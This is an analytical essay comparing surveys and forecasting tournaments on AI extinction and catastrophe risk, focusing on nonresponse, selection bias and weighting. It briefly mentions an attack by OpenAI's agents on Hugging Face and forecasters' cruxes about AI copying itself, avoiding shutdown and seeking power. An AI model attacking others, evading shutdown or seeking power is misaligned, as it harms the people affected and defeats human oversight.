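Thomas Dietterich objected to assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. His objection applies to the question about the long-run effects of such intelligence. It is weaker against the general question on extinction or disempowerment, because that question is about "future AI advances" and someone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%. But Dietterich's answers to both questions are missing, because a person who refuses the survey over one question answers none of the others.

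Grace knows of a few people who refuse on principle to take part. What she calls a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of nonrespondents, which she thinks is too high. If that figure were right for 2024, and none of the refusers was worried, the true share of worried researchers would be about 46%, assuming that the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. In 2024 the organisers also gave people a link for explaining why they were declining. Twelve of the roughly 18,000 nonrespondents used it, and two of those feared the consequences of such research. Their concerns included campaigns to slow AI progress and the attention that long-term risks take from "systemic problems". Twelve explanations are too few to show much about the rest, and Grace points out that even "don't have time" may reflect an opinion, because someone more worried might have found the time.

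Critics complain that the organisers belong to the circle that worries about AI. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and its invitations have listed affiliations that a knowledgeable recipient would recognise. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its alarm about AI. Response rates showed no systematic difference, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. MIRI's logo could also have attracted some worried people and put off as many sceptics, leaving the response rate unchanged but the pool of respondents more worried. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test.

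Critics worry most about the low response rate. AI Impacts replies that it is normal, citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton in which the expected response rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. That is a fair defence of the organisers' competence, but nonresponse can cause just as much bias when its rate is normal.

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed drawing perhaps 4,000 authors at random and offering them $100 each, instead of spending about $138,000 on payments to a far larger group. If this tripled the 2024 response rate to 30%, it would cost $120,000 and narrow the bounds on a result of 51% from 5–95% to 15–85%. It isn't clear that more money would raise the response rate that much. In the same discussion, the critic doubted a claim that higher pay had lowered the response rate, but accepted that it might not raise it by much. Grace says that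 AI Impacts has tried different amounts over the years, and she lists paying some people far more than $50 as a remaining way to estimate the bias.

A small trial of this kind would be more useful than another large round. If 500 randomly chosen authors got a much better offer and half of them replied, the organisers could see whether the extra respondents gave lower estimates. If so, the 51% would need correcting. Otherwise, there would be less reason to worry about the authors who still didn't reply.

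### The missing laboratory staff

The organisers invite only people who published at these venues in the relevant year. This excludes some researchers, including many of the frontier-company staff who the organisers think are underrepresented, and a higher response rate would not fix that.

The omission probably matters little for a claim about AI researchers in general. Suppose missing company staff would make up 5% of a complete list. If all of them were worried, the 51% would rise to 53%, and if none were, it would fall to 48%. The omission matters much more to anyone who wants the views of the people who build the most advanced systems, since they know about unreleased models and internal safety tests. Their salaries and shares also depend on the technology, which might lower their estimates, while those who joined a laboratory to make AI safer might give higher ones.

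AI Impacts' survey largely misses laboratory staff, and the available evidence about them comes from even more selective pools. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, so these interviews can't fill the gap in the survey.

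### A larger survey with a different question

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the other large survey of AI researchers, which people often cite against AI Impacts. They asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which presents the result as a corrective to media hype. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

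The two results are compatible, since the same person may give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance at some point in the future and still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. AI Impacts' own respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In the 2024 round, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3% therefore measures how many researchers put existential risk first, and is only weak evidence of how probable researchers think it is.

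O'Donovan's survey is open to the same doubts. AI Impacts reports that it was 53% larger than the 2023 round but had a response rate of 4%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true share of researchers most worried about existential risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 96%. Anyone who dismisses AI Impacts' figures because nine in ten people didn't answer has even more reason to dismiss O'Donovan's.

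AI Impacts also says that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to ask in a way that outsiders can't check, don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and seem to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. These criticisms come from the organiser of a rival survey, and the last also looks weaker because AI Impacts excluded 23% of the replies to its own 2024 round, though for a clear reason. The size of O'Donovan's survey is no reason to trust it more, but its open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents.

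### A survey of 103 researchers

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. The survey is probably a poll by the online publication Cybernews, since the date and subject match. Playtech's Romanian report on that poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The two figures are consistent if at least another 10% wanted to stop it.

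Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a looser requirement than AI Impacts' rule of publication in one of six venues. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Ten people (9.7%) expected an extremely negative effect.

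"Very plausible" is not a probability, so these answers can't be compared with the 51%. The question about pace is easier to compare. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a faster one. A rise from 34% to more than half would be a large shift in under two years, and there had been reasons for one, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a result near 50% from 103 people has a random error of about ten points either way, the two surveys worded the question differently, and the people Cybernews recruited online may have been more worried to begin with. Without knowing how many researchers Cybernews approached and how it found them, it is impossible to tell whether opinion changed or the surveys reached different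 groups of people.

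## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and argued about them from June to October. Some were experts on those threats and the rest were superforecasters. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy and good reasoning, and it took far more work than AI Impacts' survey, which takes about 15 minutes and doesn't pay more for better forecasts. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and mostly they couldn't.

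The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including a summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute. But that summary also gives 88 as the number of superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.

### How people got in

Philip Tetlock's research team advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2022. The team sought people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The advertisement included an endorsement from Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Interested people filled in a form about their views on existential risk. They could also leave an email address on another sign-up page, *Expression of interest for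 the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers also contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised through blogs and Twitter.

Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The published procedure therefore selects for expertise, not opinion. The form did ask about people's views, but that doesn't prove the answers affected selection. However, the analysts could choose only among people who had come forward. A researcher who finds the idea of extinction by AI silly is unlikely to read the Effective Altruism Forum, and even less likely to spend three hours a week debating the idea.

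Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in an appendix to its report that the experts who signed up can't be called representative of their fields.

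The superforecasters had qualified years earlier in tournaments whose questions were mostly about politics or economics and had deadlines within about two years.

### Four stages and the prizes

Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise once more. The tournament had 59 questions, many with several deadlines, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

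The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once the outcomes were known. They couldn't do that for 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for those questions. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The reasoning is that if skilled people tend towards the truth, predicting their answers is much like predicting the outcome. If the whole group shares an error, however, participants score well by predicting the mistaken answer.

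### The forecasts for AI

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. It counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
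| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The groups therefore disagree about how soon AI might become dangerous as well as how dangerous it is.

An "expert forecast" from this tournament can refer to quite different groups of experts. The expert figures in the table come only from the AI specialists. The tournament's best-known results, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, are also expert medians, but they cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. For some questions on AI spending and progress, so few specialists answered that *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* pools experts from every field. About two thirds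 of the experts who answered those questions worked on AI or on existential risk in general.

Selection through EA could explain a good part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. If 42% of the 30 AI experts had been to an EA meetup, as in the whole expert group, that would be about 13 people. In the most extreme case, where those 13 gave the highest answers, the median of the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the original 30 answers, which might be well below 12%. Removing the 9% of superforecasters with EA contact would barely matter, because even if all eight had given the highest answers, the median would move down by only four places out of 88. These percentages don't show that selection did cause the gap. Comparing the medians of AI experts with and without EA ties would be a much better test, although a noisy one with groups of 13 and 17. Attending one meetup is also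 a loose measure of someone's ties to the movement.

### Who stayed

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave drop-out rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If those rates apply to the original 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished, and the experts' share of the pool fell from 47% to 35%. Published counts from a survey after the tournament suggest a smaller gap, with 78 of the 89 superforecasters (88%) and at most 23 of the 32 AI experts (72%) answering about extinction. The 51% is uncertain, because the commenter may have used a stricter definition of dropping out, or AI experts may have stayed longer than other experts.

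Drop-out probably affected the debate more than the median forecasts. The final figures include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so most of those who dropped out must have submitted a forecast first. But after leaving, they could no longer explain their reasoning to superforecasters or respond to theirs.

The same commenter suspected that the experts who put up with the tournament were unusually open to strange ideas, and so unusually ready to believe in extinction by AI. Spending months on a forecasting contest is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an academic. The commenter's suspicion is plausible but untested. One participant who replied gave more ordinary reasons for staying, such as having made a commitment and wanting the money. Another did less than planned because everything took so long. One forecast about pandemics took 90 minutes, and teammates often took more than a week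 to give feedback.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

If the groups had differed only in what they knew, sharing it should have brought them together. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if extinction were coming than if it were not. A probability of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.38% is about 1 to 262, so the experts' odds are eight times higher. If both groups started from the same odds, the experts' evidence must have pointed towards extinction eight times as strongly. Once everyone had seen all of the evidence and agreed on its strength, they would have ended up with the same odds, although these need not have been halfway between the two groups. The gap persisted, so either the evidence never got across or the groups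 disagreed about how strong it was.

Participants surely failed to get some of their arguments across to each other. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was among the more worried about AI, wrote an account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. The organisers told participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of AI enthusiasm, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Others blamed slow written exchanges between mostly anonymous usernames,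 or thought that mixed teams of experts and superforecasters had made people stubborn.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimate is decent evidence that these participants had a biased view of other people's opinions. Their forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who expects the danger to come from much more capable future systems would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

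The disagreement wasn't mainly about whether human-level AI was coming. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, would exist by 2070. This raised superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because fewer people answered this survey.) The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrowed the relative gap more, with medians of 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

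ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and GPT-4 the following March. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their forecasts. If missing information about AI's abilities had been the main cause of the disagreement, more of them should have changed their forecasts after those two releases, though the sample was small.

### Experts selected for worry

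People often study existential risk or go into AI safety work because the risks worry them, which could skew the expert pool upward. Contact with the EA community and the open call would then add to the skew. Experts in other fields also gave higher risks than superforecasters did. For a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, domain experts gave a median of 8.14% and superforecasters 3.62%. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear threats. This looks like a general tendency to worry, which the recruitment could have selected for, but a consistent person might also raise several estimates together because AI could help someone make a weapon.

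The pathogen question also gives a reason not to assume that the more worried group is wrong. Astral Codex Ten estimates from centuries of past plagues that the chance of such a plague by 2100 would be about 20% if nothing had changed. Better medicine is a reason to forecast a lower chance, and both groups did, but the more worried experts stayed closer to the historical rate.

Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, and in both groups the better scorers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers, the 16 superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, and the five AI experts had a median of 0.24%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing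 forecasts with each other, so familiarity could explain their advantage, which makes their reciprocal scores poor evidence that they know more about the year 2100.

Which group is right matters a great deal for some decisions. Clancy, who calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for catastrophes from biotechnology, used them to judge whether society should speed up science. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should consider faster science harmful. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, a person would have to value the future far more highly to reach that conclusion.

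### Superforecasters selected for quiet times

The superforecasters' entry rule may have its own skew, in the other direction. Tournaments often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Imagine 100 questions about whether something dramatic will happen within a year. A cautious forecaster always says 2%, and a jumpier one always says 15%. If five of the events happen, the cautious forecaster's score is

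$$0.05 \times 0.98^2 + 0.95 \times 0.02^2 = 0.048$$

and the jumpier forecaster's is 0.058. Organisers who pick the better scorer will pick the cautious one. But if 20 of the events happen, the scores become 0.192 and 0.163, and the jumpier forecaster is the better of the two. A tournament held in a quiet period can therefore select people whose habits will fail them in a turbulent one.

The example exaggerates the problem, because real superforecasters don't give the same answer to every question. Some of the tournament's sceptics also pointed out that most predictions of sudden transformation have failed, so cautious forecasts about AI could be right.

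### The first questions with answers

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scores the forecasts on 38 short-range questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about progress in AI. Three of these were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The institute's article about the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

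| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes had been independent tests, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the experts only by a factor of two to four.

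This fits the worry that superforecasters are too attached to the status quo. On the climate questions, however, both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, and this made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

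Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be luck. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that changed slowly. Caution improves accuracy in those conditions, so the superforecasters' overall score doesn't show how they would do in a period of upheaval. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

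The scoring gave little support to either camp's view of the long run. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so nobody can dismiss either the worried or the unworried participants as the bad forecasters. Skill at the two tasks may still be related. The 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, give a rough measure of anyone's skill, which can hide a weak relationship.

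The AI results also test only one part of the argument for a catastrophe. They show that AI became capable faster than most participants expected. Participants disagreed more about whether very capable AI would then kill people, and a mathematics test provides almost no evidence about that. A superforecaster who took the four misses seriously might expect AGI sooner, but when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction was still only 1%. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

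### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the EA community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

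The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, so the sceptics had little to do with it in those cases.

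An average of all 22 forecasts would be meaningless as an estimate of anyone's opinion. If each person held their group's final median, the average would be about 10%, a figure neither group believed. With 15 sceptics and 7 concerned participants it would be 6.4%, and with the numbers reversed it would be 13.7%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed and decided how many of each to include, so their selection in effect set the average in advance.

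The participants' reasons for disagreeing are more useful, because a reason doesn't depend on how many people on each side hold it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%, where severe harm means extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. Much of the gap in forecasts for 2100 therefore comes from when people expect the harm, though the thousand-year question also covers outcomes short of extinction.

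The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before raising their estimates. The concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the disagreement. This is also the best evidence that the groups differed in more than the information they had.

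The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views of 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned would be reassured if it did not. But the institute calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups' other cruxes were mostly different. Those of the concerned were about research on controlling AI, while those of the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

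Recruitment may still have affected the list of cruxes. Worried researchers outside EA might have put more weight on war or deliberate misuse, and sceptical machine-learning researchers might have raised technical objections that superforecasters didn't think of. A different 22 people would change the average forecast and could add cruxes, but they wouldn't make the existing cruxes wrong. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

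## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and samples of the public

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts differently for its next large AI project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025. Experts in the 2022 tournament had put themselves forward, and many had ties to effective altruism. For LEAP, the institute drew up lists of suitable people and invited them. Panelists answer five or six forecasting questions about AI roughly once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment and the first three surveys, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public took part.

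### Who got an invitation

The target population is the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, a wider group than the conference authors in most earlier surveys. The institute divided it into four categories. For computer scientists, it took the 200 most-cited authors in AI, 100 highly cited authors at earlier career stages, and lead authors on top-reviewed papers at two conferences. It found economists through citations of work on AI, technology and growth, and through a standing panel of prominent US economists. For industry, it combined contributors to leading AI models with randomly chosen technical staff at heavily funded AI companies. For policy, it picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

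To get enough participants, the institute then extended most of the lists. It also let invited people recommend others, asking each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a sensible precaution, because people otherwise tend to recommend friends who think like them.

| Category | First lists | Extended lists | Took part | Share of extended lists |
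|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

(The other 59 experts presumably came mostly through recommendations. The institute also moved people between categories to match their current jobs, so the final panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.)

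The 7% response rate is even lower than that of AI Impacts' latest survey, though LEAP requires a monthly commitment, while the survey takes 15 minutes. By contrast, about 90% of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited took part.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had more trouble recruiting for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate study for the institute. They wanted about 50 people from industry and 50 from policy. They sent about 2,200 invitations to industry staff and 594 to policy researchers, and got 27 and 24 participants respectively. To take part, economists needed a doctorate, a job with an organisation in an OECD country, and either several hundred citations or a post at a leading institution. Before sending the invitations, the organisers used an AI system with web search to check many of the candidates. After the survey, they used an improved version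 to decide whom to exclude.

LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, the median superforecaster 90 minutes, and the median member of the public 29 minutes.

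The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and by 4% between the second and third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By February 2026, the panel's forecasts on AI progress came from 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. Compared with everyone who had taken part in the first three surveys, the panel had lost about a third of its experts and half of its members of the public, but hardly any superforecasters.

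Drop-out on this scale can create a false trend, because the average changes if the people who leave had different views from those who stay. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by comparing the same people over time. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. Both groups had raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. This shows a real change among those who stayed, though they may follow AI more closely than those who left.

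### What filling categories fixes

In the 2012–2013 poll, the groups that replied most readily raised the overall figure for catastrophe. LEAP prevents this by weighting its four categories equally, so policy experts, who are 35% of the panel, count for 25% of the result.

The equal weights are a choice, since no real population of AI experts is exactly one quarter economists. They also don't correct for differences in who takes part within each category. To check for this, the institute compared respondents with the people on its first lists. Experience and academic prominence were similar, but 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited.

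These figures give a rare direct measurement of differential response among AI experts, although for affiliation rather than opinion. People with EA ties were about 2.3 times as likely to take part as others, and laboratory staff only about 0.4 times as likely. (The institute defined EA ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk.)

A survey can heavily overrepresent people with EA ties while only fairly mildly overrepresenting people worried about AI. Suppose 14% of the people invited have EA ties, and that 80% of them, but only 40% of everyone else, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Then 46% of those invited are worried in this sense. If people with EA ties are 2.3 times as likely to take part, and worry does not otherwise affect participation, 51% of respondents are worried. Worried people overall are only about 1.2 times as likely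 to take part as the rest, because most of them have no EA ties.

The institute corrects the imbalances with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. To bring the EA share down from 28% to 14%, the analysts count each respondent with EA ties as half a person and everyone else as 1.19. This changes the balance of other characteristics, such as age or continent, so they adjust those in turn, go back to the first, and repeat until every characteristic is close to its target. After raking, people with EA ties made up 12% of the first survey's respondents and laboratory staff 16%.

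Raking hardly changed the results of the first three surveys. The typical change in an expert median was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. However, those surveys covered topics such as electricity use, drug sales and self-driving taxis, on which there is little reason to expect EA members to have unusual views. There is more reason to expect them to differ on catastrophe. If panelists with EA ties gave an average of 20% and the others 5%, raking would lower the overall mean from 9.2% to 7.1%. The early surveys therefore don't show that forecasts of catastrophe are equally robust.

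Raking also assumes that people who declined would have answered like similar people who accepted. This assumption is least convincing for laboratory staff, because a small number of them represent many colleagues. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so some of the most relevant knowledge is missing from the forecast.

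### Few differences between experts

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four categories of expert, such as consistent scepticism among economists or consistent enthusiasm among people from industry. They compared every pair of categories on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 5%.

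This result is weaker than it sounds because the categories are small. The institute measures the gap between two groups by how often a randomly chosen member of one forecasts more progress than a randomly chosen member of the other. Ignoring ties, the expert forecasts more progress than the member of the public in about 58% of pairs on average. With only 70 people in each group, that figure would have to reach about 60% to be statistically significant. A test would therefore often miss a gap between two categories of expert as large as the one between experts and the public.

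A category label such as "economists" is also an imprecise guide to a group's forecast, even when one organisation does the recruiting. In February 2026 LEAP asked its panel an abridged version of the economic study's questions. The median economist in LEAP gave 20% to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, compared with 10% for the median economist in the other study. The same institute had recruited both groups, partly from the same kinds of list. The other study started four months earlier, which may explain part of the gap, and months of answering questions about AI may have changed the LEAP panelists' views. LEAP's superforecasters also gave a higher figure than the other study's, 15% compared with 10%. The two groups of economists agreed much more closely about the consequences, forecasting US growth in 2030 of 3.0% and 3.3% a year if progress is rapid.

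Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers in the first three surveys. Their forecasts about progress were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in most of the rest. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. However, superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved medicines by 2040, while experts expected 25%. By spring 2026, superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress in AI's abilities too. They expected that by 2028 an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

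The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts, and more on 21%. Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the share of sales from AI-discovered drugs at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. On questions where people could give a range, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

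This agreement between groups does not make the forecasts accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. One in four superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so on this question a minority was probably closer to the truth than the median of a balanced panel.

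### A broader pool or easier questions

In 2022, AI experts gave extinction by 2100 eight times the probability that superforecasters did. Agreement in LEAP is close, but the panel's early questions were mostly about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The 2022 participants also agreed much more on such questions than on AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. LEAP's close agreement may therefore reflect its questions rather than better recruitment, and only a question about catastrophe would allow a fair comparison between the 2022 and LEAP pools.

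Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of an AI catastrophe as the tournament (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years). Ezra Karger of the institute explains the tournament's definition in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

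| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
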